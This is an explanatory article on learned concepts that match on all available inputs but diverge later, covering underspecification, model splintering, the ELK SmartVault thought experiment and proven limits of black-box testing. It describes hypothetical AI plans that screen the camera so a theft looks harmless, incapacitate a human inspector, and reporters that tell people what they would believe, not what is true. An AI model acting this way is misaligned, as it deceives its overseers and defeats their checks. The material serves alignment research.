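# Learned concepts that agree on every input available now and diverge later

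## What it means for two concepts to agree on every available input

A machine learning system learns a rule from examples, and usually more than one rule fits them. Sometimes two rules give the same answer on every case anyone can check today but different answers on later cases. This makes testing difficult in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, because a system that follows the wrong rule will pass every check that a system following the right one would pass.

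Suppose users rate each of an assistant's answers with a thumb up or a thumb down, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The developers want good advice, but based on the ratings alone, "good advice" could mean either advice the user will approve of or advice that will leave the user better off. Suppose also that every rating so far comes from a small errand whose outcome the user saw before clicking.

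| Case | Will the user approve? | Will the user benefit? |
|---|---|---|
| A corrected spreadsheet formula, which the user tries at once | Yes | Yes |
| Directions to a pharmacy that closed last year, rated after the walk | No | No |
| Help with a form, which the office accepts the same day | Yes | Yes |
| A recipe that leaves out the oven temperature | No | No |
| *Later:* a confident savings plan, rated today, that loses half the money in six years | Yes | No |

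The first four rows fit both readings equally well, and only the savings plan favours one over the other. How far approval and benefit diverge in deployed assistants is an empirical question with its own evidence. *Reward splintering for AI design* discusses a closely related case, in which an AI gets its reward when a person clicks "I'm happy with that interaction". The AI then adds a feature for smiling to its model of the world. In the old data, the smile and the click almost always occur together, so the reward might belong to the click, the smile or some mixture. They stop occurring together when one person smiles but leaves before the survey appears, and another clicks at random out of boredom.

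A *concept* here is a rule for sorting or judging cases, treated as a function that takes an input and returns an answer. The *intended concept* is the rule that the developers want the system to follow, in this case benefit. A *proxy concept* is a different rule that gives the same answers as the intended one on some set of inputs, in this case approval. An input is everything the system receives before it answers, including the earlier conversation and the date if it gets them. *Available inputs* are those that anyone has observed or that a tester could produce by now. A *separating input* is one on which the intended concept and the proxy give different answers. The correlation between two concepts is *complete* when they agree on every input in the set under discussion. An *input-only test* uses only available inputs and the system's answers to them, and nothing about the system's weights,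 its activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to an answer) or its training.

Two concepts are completely correlated only relative to a set of inputs. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), a paper on image and text classifiers, uses two distributions to define this. On the source distribution, which supplies the labelled examples, any two candidate concepts have a correlation coefficient of exactly 1. On the target distribution, where the classifier will be used and there are no labels, the coefficient is below 1. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a parallel definition for systems that pursue goals, in which a training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if, on every training distribution, exactly the same ways of behaving are optimal for both.

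### Underspecification and model splintering

The worry has two main sources, both from 2020. One is in ordinary machine learning. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples the developers set aside before training. In the paper's first version, from November 2020, they already name this as a key reason why models do unexpectedly badly once in use. Held-out examples come from the same domain as the training examples and carry the same correlations, so they are poor for telling the predictors apart. Practitioners nonetheless tend to treat such predictors as interchangeable.

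Two concepts are completely correlated when they give the same answer on every available input. Equal accuracy is a weaker condition. Two classifiers that each get 95 of 100 held-out images right may err on different images, so their answers can differ on as many as ten. Someone who compared their answers instead of their scores would notice.

The other source is the work of Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who introduced the idea of *model splintering*. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes it as what happens when the features or concepts on which someone built a goal break down. The idea is that most everyday concepts are bundles of features that happen to occur together. "Happiness" covers a feeling, a smile, some brain chemistry and a tendency to say "I am happy" in surveys,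 and while these occur together, nobody has to decide which of them the word refers to. Underspecification describes a training procedure at the time of training, while splintering happens later, when the features stop occurring together and the choice between them starts to matter.

### Why more inputs do not help

Let *A* be the set of available inputs, *f* the intended concept and *g* the proxy, with *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every *x* in *A*. Suppose a tester has to work out, by asking questions, which of two systems computes *f* and which computes *g*.

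The tester picks the first input before seeing any answer, so both systems get the same input. Because it lies in *A*, they give the same answer. The choice of the second input can depend only on the first input and its answer, which are the same for both systems, so the second input and its answer are also the same. This repeats until the test ends, leaving the tester with two identical records, so the procedure reaches the same verdict on both systems.

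If two systems agree on every available input, no test limited to those inputs can tell them apart, however many inputs there are. This holds even when the tester is an expert attacker or another AI that adapts to every reply. If the test involves chance, both systems pass with the same probability. The argument also covers systems whose answers vary at random, provided that on each available input both give each answer with the same probability.

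If the test passes the intended *f*-system with probability *p*, it also passes the proxy *g*-system with probability *p*. It therefore wrongly fails the intended system with probability 1 − *p* and wrongly passes the proxy with probability *p*. These two error rates always sum to 1, as they would if a coin toss decided the result.

A tester who knows the right answers can distinguish two concepts by random sampling even if they rarely disagree. If they disagree on one in a thousand of the inputs the tester can draw, 3,000 draws will include at least one of those inputs about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). If they disagree on one in a million, the tester needs about three million draws for the same chance, which is tedious but possible. If they agree on every input the tester can draw, no number of draws will distinguish them.

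The system may well have learned the intended concept rather than the proxy, and someone who knows which rules a given training method tends to produce may have good grounds for thinking so. The test does not change how likely the intended concept is relative to the proxy. It does rule out every rule that disagrees with the intended concept somewhere in *A*, which is a great many rules if *A* is broad. The argument does not apply to methods that look inside the system.

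A sceptic could doubt that complete correlation ever occurs, because a language model accepts almost any text and a tester who suspects the approval rule can write a question about savings. Whether this objection holds depends on why the input that would separate the two concepts was missing.

### Three ways to lack a separating input

Two concepts often agree on every available input because the situation that would separate them has not come up yet. The standard example is death. According to Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) in *Concept Extrapolation*, people once defined death as the heart stopping, which was easy to check and came with permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain. Then medicine advanced, and a patient whose heart had stopped could be out of bed the next day. A police AI using the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Its makers could not have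 discovered this problem from death records from 1850, however many they collected.

A tester in 1850 could perhaps have imagined the operation. For a system that reads text, a description of an imagined case is itself an available input, so testers are often limited by their imagination. For a system that watches an operating theatre through a camera, a written description is a different input from the event. The system may also bring about the new situation itself. In Armstrong's toy case from the AXRP interview, an AI's reward depends on images of people. Images of smiling people have the word "happy" written across them, and images of people who aren't smiling have the word "sad". The word and the face match perfectly until the AI gains the ability to change the text on the images it produces.

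Testers cannot produce some other inputs even when they can describe them exactly. The obstacle is sometimes physical. For example, nobody can give a fusion reactor's controller real readings from a plasma hotter than any machine can make. The obstacle can also be computational. If a system behaves differently when it receives a message with a certain digital signature, a tester without the private key cannot write that message, as long as the signature scheme holds. Other inputs are too dangerous to produce. To learn what a grid controller does when it could really black out a city, a tester has to give it the chance to do so. A simulation helps only if the system cannot distinguish it from the real situation, or follows a rule for which the difference doesn't matter.

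The remaining possibility is that the input is there and nobody can say which answer is right. Friedl and colleagues describe a system that learns to judge whether pieces of computer code are correct, from labels that a human engineer supplies. All the labels in training are accurate. Two rules fit them: "the code is correct" and "the engineer would call it correct". Now someone hands the system code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find. (A system that reports what a human would believe, in place of what is true, goes by the name *human simulator*.)

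In this situation the two concepts disagree on an available input, the faulty code. A system that tracks correctness and one that tracks the engineer's opinion would visibly give different answers to it, so the argument about identical records does not apply. However, the tester lacks the correct label, and so has no way to mark the answer "correct" when the system gives it.

The tester can still learn something from the engineer's opinion, which is easy to get. If the engineer calls some code correct and the system calls it faulty, the system is not just reproducing the engineer's opinion. It might have found a real fault, made a mistake, or followed some third rule. Agreement between the two is less useful, because without the correct label the tester can't tell whether the rules give different answers for that code.

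More data will not always supply the label. In another example from Friedl and colleagues, a drone sends its laser range measurements straight to a human operator, who has the same readings as the drone but cannot interpret them. Sometimes a better instrument supplies the label. Astronomers inferred the existence of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but they could not check the inference directly until September 1846, when Johann Galle found the planet with a telescope and corrected its calculated position by one degree.

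The savings plan from the table shows how a case can move from one kind to another. Until someone asks for such a plan, the situation has not come up. Once a user or tester asks for one, the input is available, but nobody can be sure of the label for six years.

### Existence, computation and intention

Discussions of this subject easily confuse three questions: whether there are rival concepts that fit the data and would later diverge, which of them the system computes, and which the developers intended.

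Some rival concept always agrees with the learned one on every available input and diverges elsewhere, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed with the invented colour word "grue". The more useful question is whether a learning method might plausibly pick up a rival that diverges on inputs the system will actually meet. Unlabelled data help answer it. Armstrong's example in the AXRP interview is a set of images with one handwritten digit above another, where two zeros are labelled "zero" and two ones are labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper left curve of either zero would distinguish the labelled images just as well, as would hundreds of other fragments. If the new, unlabelled images show a zero above a one, the split worth worrying about is top against bottom. If they show digits spliced together from left and right halves, it is a different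 split. Daniels and colleagues turn this into a method that needs no new labels to find such rivals. They train several classifiers that all fit the labelled data and push them to disagree on some of the unlabelled inputs. The share of unlabelled inputs on which the candidate concepts differ is called the *mix rate*.

To find out which concept a deployed model computes, someone can run it on an input where the two concepts give different, known answers, or examine its internals. The model may follow neither concept, or a blend of the two. A set of rival classifiers does not reveal which rule the deployed model follows, however well the set covers the possibilities, because they are different models.

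No measurement of the system can settle what its developers intended, because their intention is a fact about people. Daniels and colleagues need only a few labelled examples from the target distribution to choose among their classifiers, but a person has to supply those labels and know what they want. Sometimes the person may not want any single thing. Armstrong points out that the old notion of temperature has two legitimate successors, the quantity in modern physics and the felt difference between a hot day and a cold one. Similarly, developers who asked for "good advice" may never have considered whether the assistant should press a smoker who has no wish to quit. Until they decide, there is no intended answer for the system to get right or wrong.

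### Why an alarm for unfamiliar inputs is not enough

An obvious safeguard is to have the system flag inputs that look unlike its training data, which machine learning researchers call out-of-distribution detection. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that many of these methods measure something else. Some measure whether a classifier's internal features for an input lie far from those it produced in training. Others measure the classifier's uncertainty about which of its known labels to give. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs can label an aeroplane with great confidence if the aeroplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs.

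Their experiments support this. They trained a small image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by feature distance. The detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance, because the classifier's training had not required the features that distinguish dogs from cats. Across 14 larger models, the uncertainty methods accepted an average of more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images as familiar, at a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar ones. The models were also uncertain about ordinary training-type images that contained several objects, although nothing about those images was new.

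Better detectors would reduce these errors, but unfamiliarity and separation are different properties. Typed digits are unfamiliar to a system that has seen only handwriting, yet every sensible candidate for the concept "seven" gives the same answer on a typed seven. A request for a savings plan may use the same words and tone as thousands of earlier requests, even though approval and benefit differ on it. If two concepts agree on all the training data, any input that separates them is new in the strict sense that the training set did not contain it. A detector that flagged everything new in that sense would catch every separating input, along with nearly every other question that users ask. When it flagged the savings plan, the operator would still not know that approval and benefit differ there, which of them the assistant follows, or which the developers intended.

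## The truthful reporter and the human simulator

When an alarm flags an unfamiliar input, the operator still has to find out what is wrong. The obvious next step is to ask the system, which may have information the operator lacks. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study whether developers could train a system to answer such questions truthfully when they cannot check the answers themselves. They wrote the paper for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment. The paper contains no experiments and bases its argument on a thought experiment about a diamond and a camera.

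### The diamond and the camera

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond from thieves. It has a camera and many moving parts that can trap or block an intruder. The owner can watch the camera feed but doesn't know how to operate all the parts, so an AI operates them.

The core of this AI is a *predictor*, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate the forecast videos, and another model learns to predict their ratings. A search procedure then checks many action sequences and picks one whose forecast video has a high predicted rating. The actions may be far too complicated for the owner to follow, but the owner only has to recognise a good ending, with the diamond still on its pedestal.

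The search favours any plan that ends in a good-looking video. One such plan traps the robber. Another lets the robber leave with the diamond, but puts a screen in front of the camera to show a film of the untouched room. Both plans produce the same video, so people rate them the same.

More cameras would help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat them all, and because the owner would be installing sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. They count a person who visits the vault and writes a report as one more sensor. In the worst case, the AI incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself.

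To correctly forecast a picture of a diamond when the diamond was gone, the predictor had to represent the screen somewhere in its calculations. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" says that the model "knows" about the screen in this sense. The paper does not formally define knowledge, but one sign it uses is a feature of the computation that reliably tracks the fact and improves the forecasts by doing so.

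To extract this knowledge, they add a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answers are truthful, the owner can reject every plan for which the answer is "no", even without understanding how the trick works.

The reporter needs training examples with known answers. The simplest strategy is to let a weak AI run the vault in ways that people can fully follow. This AI sometimes tampers with the camera, but so clumsily that everyone notices. People label these examples, the reporter learns to match the labels, and the developers hope it will also answer truthfully about plans that nobody can follow. Christiano and colleagues find this hope plausible at first sight, because the predictor has already worked out the situation and putting the result into words may be the most natural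 way to answer.

### What each reporter computes

To find out what else the training could produce, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* assumes that the predictor and the people both reason with a *Bayes net*, a graph in which each node is a variable, such as whether the diamond is in the room or the voltage on a wire. Arrows run from each variable to the ones that depend on it, and probabilities describe how they depend on it. Once some of the variables are known, inference gives probabilities for the others.

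The predictor fixes the variables for the actions and the first part of the video, infers the rest, and uses the result to predict the second part. People use a different net, with their own variables. When they label a training example, they watch both parts of the video, look at the actions, infer what happened, and answer from the variables relevant to the question.

A *direct translator* is a reporter that converts the predictor's variables into the human ones. Suppose people have one variable for the diamond's location, with the values "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor may instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator searches the points until it finds the diamond, then looks up which human value covers that place.

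A *human simulator* takes from the predictor only the actions and the two parts of the video, runs the human inference on them, and gives the answer a person would reach after seeing the same things.

Let *z* be the state of the world the predictor infers, *a* the actions and *v* the whole video. Let *T* be the correct conversion from the predictor's variables to the human ones, and *H* what a person infers from a video and a list of actions. The direct translator answers from *T*(*z*), and the human simulator answers from *H*(*v*, *a*). The developers chose training examples that people could follow, so both give the same answer to every training question. In the terms used earlier, truth is the intended concept and human belief is the proxy, and the two are perfectly correlated on the training set.

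Now take the plan with the screen, and suppose the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The following numbers are invented. Before watching, a person thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that these actions end in a theft. If there is a theft, the person thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the video would still show an untouched diamond. If there is no theft, the video is certain to show one. After watching a video with an untouched diamond, the person's probability of theft is

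0.01 × 0.02 / (0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.0002,

or about one in 5,000. The human simulator does the same sum and answers that the diamond is on the pedestal. Meanwhile, the predictor's variables for the space above the pedestal record empty air, and those for the inside of the robber's pack record a diamond. The direct translator reads these and answers that the diamond is gone.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Among the training examples? |
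|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robber gives up | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A screen slides slowly in front of the camera, then the robber takes the diamond | The screen arriving, then a diamond | No | No | Yes |
| The screen goes up between two frames | Diamond on the pedestal | No | Yes | No |

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to the original report, extends the last two rows into a series of ten thefts. The screen takes one second to go up the first time, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up too fast to show up on the video. The ninth and tenth thefts are nearly identical, and the direct translator gives the same answer for both. The human simulator answers "no" for the first nine and "yes" for the tenth. That "yes" would seem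 normal to someone who saw only the tenth video.

The two reporters have identical loss, the measure of error that training reduces, on the training examples. The data therefore don't determine which one gradient descent, the usual training procedure, will produce. If it produces the human simulator, the owner is worse off than the training results suggest, because the reporter will also give a reassuring answer about any plan that fools people watching through the camera.

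A tester could run both reporters on the hidden theft and get different answers. The input is available, but nobody knows its correct label, just as the engineer has the faulty code but cannot find the fault.

### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues organise their research as a game between a builder and a breaker, and one person can play both roles in turn. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a possible world in which the strategy might fail, including how the predictor works and how people answer questions. The builder then describes the reporter that should result, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that would do just as well in training. The builder can try to show that the breaker's world is inconsistent, or that the strategy would produce the good reporter after all. If that fails, the builder must propose a new strategy.

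For the breaker's counterexample to count, the model must understand the question and know that its answer is wrong, and the answer must be plainly wrong about something concrete. A case where a thief swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with it would count. If the thief instead replaced the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years, the case would not count, because people might disagree about whether it was still the same diamond.

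"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" acknowledges that a real neural network is unlikely to contain one tidy Bayes net. It argues that a predictor could work this way at least some of the time, and that a strategy for making any model report truthfully should not fail on such a simple one. It adds that there is no apparent reason why a messier model would be easier to train to be honest. This is a reasonable way to reject strategies, but a strategy that works in the simple case could still fail in the messy one. The paper proposes testing harder cases next.

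### Labels from better-informed people

In the simplest strategy, the person who labels the example has seen only the video and the actions, and the human simulator has access to both. The builder's first improvement is to get the label from someone who knows more. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool a colleague who is watching, and then labels the example.

Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could discover. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and exploits flaw 9. The observer happens to think of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds that nobody has exploited them, and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that copies the observer's reasoning gets this example wrong, while the direct translator gets it right as long as the predictor has recognised the trick. The example therefore separates the two, and it has a correct label.

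The breaker responds with a more diligent simulator. The observer would have understood flaw number 9 if the operator had explained it, and a reporter with plenty of computing power could find it by checking all hundred flaws before answering. This reporter would go wrong only where the predictor had missed the trick, and the direct translator would go wrong there too, so none of the new examples favours the direct translator over the simulator any longer.

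The diligent simulator still uses only human concepts. Suppose the vault's AI later discovers that some conditions that seem harmless to people can corrupt a computer's memory, through physical effects in its transistors that people do not understand. No human concept covers this attack, so the simulator answers that the diamond is safe, while the direct translator reports that it is gone.

The breaker's reply has a weak point, because nobody can do perfect inference. Some problems, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, would take impossibly long. Perhaps the developers could find training examples that require inference too hard for the simulator, while the direct translator could get the answer with little computation from work the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues leave this open. But problems too hard for the simulator may also be too hard for the predictor.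 With an encrypted message, for example, both reporters would have to guess.

If people do not understand transistors well enough, the builder can try to teach them. The next strategy uses AI assistants to speed up everything people do to improve their understanding, from reading to running experiments. Researchers have proposed several ways to keep such assistants honest, such as having two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. None is finished, but the authors assume for the sake of argument that they work. A better-educated operator can then use the transistor attack in the vault as a training example and label it correctly, and the diligent simulator fails on that example.

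The predictor learned through gradient descent, which changes a network in whatever way improves its forecasts. This time the breaker replies that, for some kinds of knowledge, this may take much less computation than learning through steps that people can understand. The paper gives the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A stronger successor might take far less computation to train than a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

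The amount of computing power matters because "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" seeks a strategy that needs only slightly more of it than training the vault's AI with no safeguards. If honesty required much more, some developers would go without it. With limited computing power, human understanding improves but still falls short of the predictor's. A reporter that does its best with this improved understanding fits every label the operator can give, but misses any attack that depends on what only the predictor understands. The counterexample relies on this limit. A developer with enough computing power for any amount of assisted science might escape it, provided that science eventually reaches everything that gradient descent finds.

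### When the best model has no diamond in it

The builder's last attempt is to give people the benefits of gradient descent directly. A speculative method called *imitative generalization* searches through possible changes to the human Bayes net, using a learned model to estimate what people would predict if they adopted each one. It selects the change that leads to the best predictions, with some preference for changes that people find believable. An operator who has adopted the changed net then runs the vault and labels the results.

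This would solve the efficiency problem, since the search could find knowledge as efficiently as the predictor's own training did. Christiano and colleagues again assume that every practical difficulty can be solved. The breaker points out that the best net for predicting video might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict the video very well but be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room. Alternatively, the net might keep a variable labelled "diamond" but change what it stands for, which could be worse because people might not notice.

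The paper calls this an *ontology mismatch*. An ontology is the set of basic things that a person or a model uses to represent the world. The paper gives a precise example based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. In this version, people live inside the grid and can't see individual cells, only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They have named the objects they infer from changes in these totals. Object D, for instance, has size five and moves diagonally. They put anything confusing that grows and shrinks into a category called "Active".

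The predictor in this world tracks every cell. To report how likely it is that a D is at a certain place and time, the direct translator adds up the probabilities the predictor assigns to cell histories with the right five-cell pattern there. The human simulator converts the same histories into block totals and works out what people would infer from the totals. The two agree as long as the totals identify the objects correctly. If some other pattern ever produced the same totals as a D, the human simulator would report a D where there was none.

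A mismatch between cells and objects is easy to describe, but the authors think such clean physical mismatches are unlikely in practice. They worry more about messy ones, in which a model represents the world in a useful way that people have no words for. They point out that some of the internals of large language models already look like this, though these models may mostly use human concepts that nobody has yet recognised in them.

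A human concept can be badly flawed and still have a correct translation. For example, an AI might know about viruses while people believe that bad air, called miasma, causes flu. If a virus spreads among ten party guests and makes them ill, the best answer to "Was there miasma?" is probably "yes", because the word refers to whatever normally makes people in one place fall ill together. If a poisoner instead targeted each guest after the party, the answer should be "no", although the guests may look just as ill. A human simulator would answer "yes" both times. Christiano and colleagues would not count this case as a win for the breaker, because the idea of miasma is too vague for an answer to be plainly wrong.

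People might still be able to understand an excellent model that is alien to them. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" compares this to receiving the program that runs our universe from the aliens who wrote it. Discovering the rules unaided might have taken people tens of thousands of years, but with the program running in front of them, they might need only a few years to match its parts to familiar things, and the right match might be obvious once found. However, the paper has no general account of how people would recognise the right match. Without such an account, training a reporter in the simple way may again produce one that does "best-effort inference in the best human-understandable" Bayes net.

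Each improvement supplies labels from a better-informed source, but some reporter can still match them by predicting what that source would conclude. The direct translator gives better answers only where the source is mistaken, and the source cannot label those cases correctly. Inspecting the vault in person has the same problem. Inspection gives true labels for thefts that fool only the camera, but the reporter may then learn to predict what a person would conclude from the camera and the inspection together. Christiano and colleagues therefore turn from data to penalties on a reporter's complexity, computation and inconsistency. Friedl and colleagues have since proved a limit on what feedback about behaviour can guarantee.

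### Why labelling mistakes favour the human simulator

So far the labels have all been correct, and the two reporters have tied. Suppose instead that the training set has 10,000 examples, and in three of them a theft fooled the labellers into writing that the diamond was safe. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone in those three cases, and training counts each answer as an error. The human simulator makes the same three mistakes as the labellers, so it gets a perfect score and the data now favour it.

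A slip of the finger would not have this effect, because neither reporter could predict it from the video. The damage comes from mistakes that follow from what the labeller saw. Hiring more labellers would not remove these mistakes if the same trick fools them all.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, regards mistakes of this kind as a central obstacle for very capable systems. Christiano and colleagues treat them as secondary, since training can produce the human simulator even when every label is correct, and they see several ways to reduce the damage. Training could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better, so that honest answers are rarely penalised. An AI critic could point out how a label might be wrong, and the labeller could then leave out the doubtful example. Developers could also find and recheck the few labels with an unusually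 large influence on the reporter.

The required error rate depends on how much data the reporter needs. If 10,000 examples are enough, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would probably leave no mistakes in the set. A billion examples would need an error rate of around one in a billion, which "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes as achievable with enough care. If training had some built-in preference for the direct translator, it could tolerate a few mistakes.

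### A family of reporters

Despite its name, a human simulator need not want to please people or have a detailed model of human psychology. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* (ELK abbreviates the title of the 2021 report) describes it as one example of a reporter that works out answers for itself instead of looking them up in the predictor. Such a reporter may be trying to answer correctly, if it can be said to try at all. It fails on hard questions because it learned to reason from questions that people could already answer, which did not give it the predictor's knowledge.

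On this account, the developers need a reporter with the right structure, and giving it an honest goal would not be enough. The essay uses "human simulator" narrowly, for reporters that reason much as people do. Christiano and colleagues gradually widen the term to cover any reporter that answers as well as it can using the most advanced model people can understand. The difference hardly matters to a tester, since all these reporters match the labels and miss thefts beyond human understanding.

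The Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outside researchers to submit training strategies and received 197 proposals. It awarded prizes to 32 of them and honourable mentions to 24, for a total of $274,000. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state, because the human simulator gives the same answer for a real diamond and a perfect film of one. ARC responded with another untruthful reporter, which uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. It picks one of the situations that a person would consider consistent with the video and answers as if that were the real one, so its answers vary with the predictor's state but do not track the truth.

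Other proposals were to detect a human simulator by checking whether another model could use its internal workings to predict human behaviour. The counterexample is a scrambled simulator, which gives the same answers through calculations that don't help the other model. Examining a reporter's internals therefore doesn't guarantee that it is truthful either, if the examination looks for only one known kind of bad reporter.

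Experiments have found something similar to a reporter that ignores the predictor. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested methods in which one language model receives another's activations and answers questions about them. They trained the model that produced the activations on facts about invented people, such as their favourite food and country of origin. The model answering the questions had never seen these facts, and it got none of the answers right.

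They then reversed the arrangement, so that only the describing model had learned about the invented people. One of the methods now gave the "correct" answer 12 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the question, compared with 10 per cent for a random choice among ten options. The model under examination had no information about these people, so correct answers beyond lucky guesses came from the describing model's own memory. This shows that a system can have access to another model's activations and still answer largely from what it has already learned. The describing model was not a human simulator, since nobody trained it on human judgments about tampering, and both models were small, with about eight billion parameters.

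### How much a worst case can show

The breaker wins by describing a single consistent world in which a strategy fails. This shows that a bad reporter could fit the training data, but not how often training would produce one. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this about their first counterexample, saying it is not obvious which reporter gradient descent would find.

They work on the worst case mainly because a method that works on human-level models could stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to invent another. Experiments on current models might not reveal this. Working on paper is also faster, because a researcher can reject many strategies in the time it takes to build and test one. They add that experimenters would learn which failures to measure even from a failed search for a general solution. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution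 exists at about 50 per cent.

One objection is that real models may translate naturally. Language models learn from text that people wrote using concepts like "diamond" and "stolen", so their internal variables may match human concepts closely enough to make the conversion *T* simple, and the more exotic mismatches may never arise. Some evidence supports this. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which still frames its problem in terms of the two reporters, cites earlier studies in which a model's internal states predicted whether a claim was true even when its written output was misleading. It also cites work in which researchers found, without labels, simple directions in a model's activations that carry information about truth.

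Other results are less encouraging. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a method similar to the simplest SmartVault strategy on two versions of the language model Llama 3.1. They trained a simple classifier on the model's activations for easy statements with known answers, then applied it to harder ones. They also tested methods that use no labels. On school mathematics problems, both approaches worked well under favourable conditions. On statements about political facts, most of the methods sorted them by political leaning rather than truth, even though the prompt was clearly about truth. On a mixture of mathematics and political opinions, many methods' predictions were at least as confident for the opinions as for the mathematics. No method was reliable across all the difficulties tested.

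These experiments are evidence against the idea that truth is always the easiest thing to learn from a model's activations. They do not measure how often training produces a human simulator, because political leaning is a different proxy from human belief. The researchers who found truth inside models could check their results only because they already knew which statements were true. Canavan and colleagues warn that these methods are most useful where nobody knows the answers, and that a failure there could go unnoticed until it did serious harm.

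Christiano and colleagues also describe what they would do if they had a powerful AI and no time to prepare. They would train many reporters, with different data and different penalties, and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that does well in training and fails later has probably become some kind of human simulator, which typically errs by missing thefts that people would also miss. They would therefore take a report of a theft that no human would have noticed seriously, even if only one reporter in twenty made it. This works only if at least one reporter has learned to read what the predictor represents.

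## What has been proved about telling such concepts apart

More testing helps tell two concepts apart if the inputs on which they differ are rare among those available for testing, but not if there are none. It is often impossible to tell which is the case from the test results alone.

### Rare disagreements and absent ones

Suppose a tester draws inputs at random from a system's present use and knows the right answer to each. The system follows the proxy, which disagrees with the intended concept on a share *e* of these inputs. The chance that *m* draws all miss the disagreement is (1 − *e*)ᵐ. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the resulting sample size, which is about ln(1/*d*)/*e* draws to find at least one disagreement with confidence 1 − *d*. With *e* at 0.001 and *d* at 0.05, the tester needs about 3,000 draws, the figure given earlier, and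 on average finds the first disagreement after 1,000.

The formula has no finite value when *e* is zero, but a test with no errors cannot establish that *e* is zero. Suppose the tester draws 10,000 inputs and the system answers all of them correctly. Setting (1 − *e*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ equal to 0.05 gives an *e* of about 0.0003, so the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the system goes wrong on no more than about 0.03 per cent of inputs like these. At that rate, an assistant that answers ten million questions a day could still get about 3,000 of them wrong.

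The 0.03 per cent applies only to the distribution the tester drew from. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that is tested on data in which snow is rare, then used by an owner in a snowy region who drives through snow on nearly every trip. If one test drive in 100,000 has snow, 10,000 test drives have about a 90 per cent chance of including none. A test result with no errors would be accurate for the test drives but almost useless for predicting how the car will perform for this owner.

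No method of estimating the risk can avoid this. Suppose one car handles snow perfectly, another fails on every snowy drive, and the owner drives in snow half the time. The true failure rates are 0 and 0.5. If the test drives included no snow, the cars have identical records, and an estimate of 0.25 is off by 0.25 for both. Moving the estimate closer to one car's true rate moves it away from the other's by the same amount. Since there is a 90 per cent chance that the test included no snow, the tester's average error across the two cars is at least about 0.23. Srivastava proves a general lower limit of (*sL*/4)(1 − *e*)ᵐ, where *s* is the rate of the risky inputs in actual use, *L* is the extra loss they cause, and (1 − *e*)ᵐ is the chance that the test includes none of them. That comes to 0.11 here, about half of 0.23, because the general limit is not the tightest possible.

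These formulas assume random draws. A tester who has thought of snow can drive in it and may find the problem on the first attempt. But a deliberate search can also fail. Cryptographers have constructed pairs of classifiers that differ on some inputs, none of which can be found by an efficient search that only queries the classifiers. These pairs were built on purpose, so they are no evidence that ordinary training produces anything similar.

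### New inputs without their labels

The owner in the snowy region could send the tester a year of camera footage. Nobody has recorded the correct steering for it, but the tester would know what conditions to expect. In machine learning, *domain adaptation* means learning from labelled examples in one setting and unlabelled examples in another. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked what has to be true for this to work reliably.

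Ben-David and colleagues examined three common assumptions. *Covariate shift* means that each input has the same correct label in both settings, and only the mix of inputs changes. *Similarity* means that the inputs in the two settings look alike by a particular measure. A *common rule* means that at least one rule available to the learner is nearly always right in both settings. Earlier work had shown that similarity and a common rule are together enough, even for the simplest learning method. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift cannot replace either of them.

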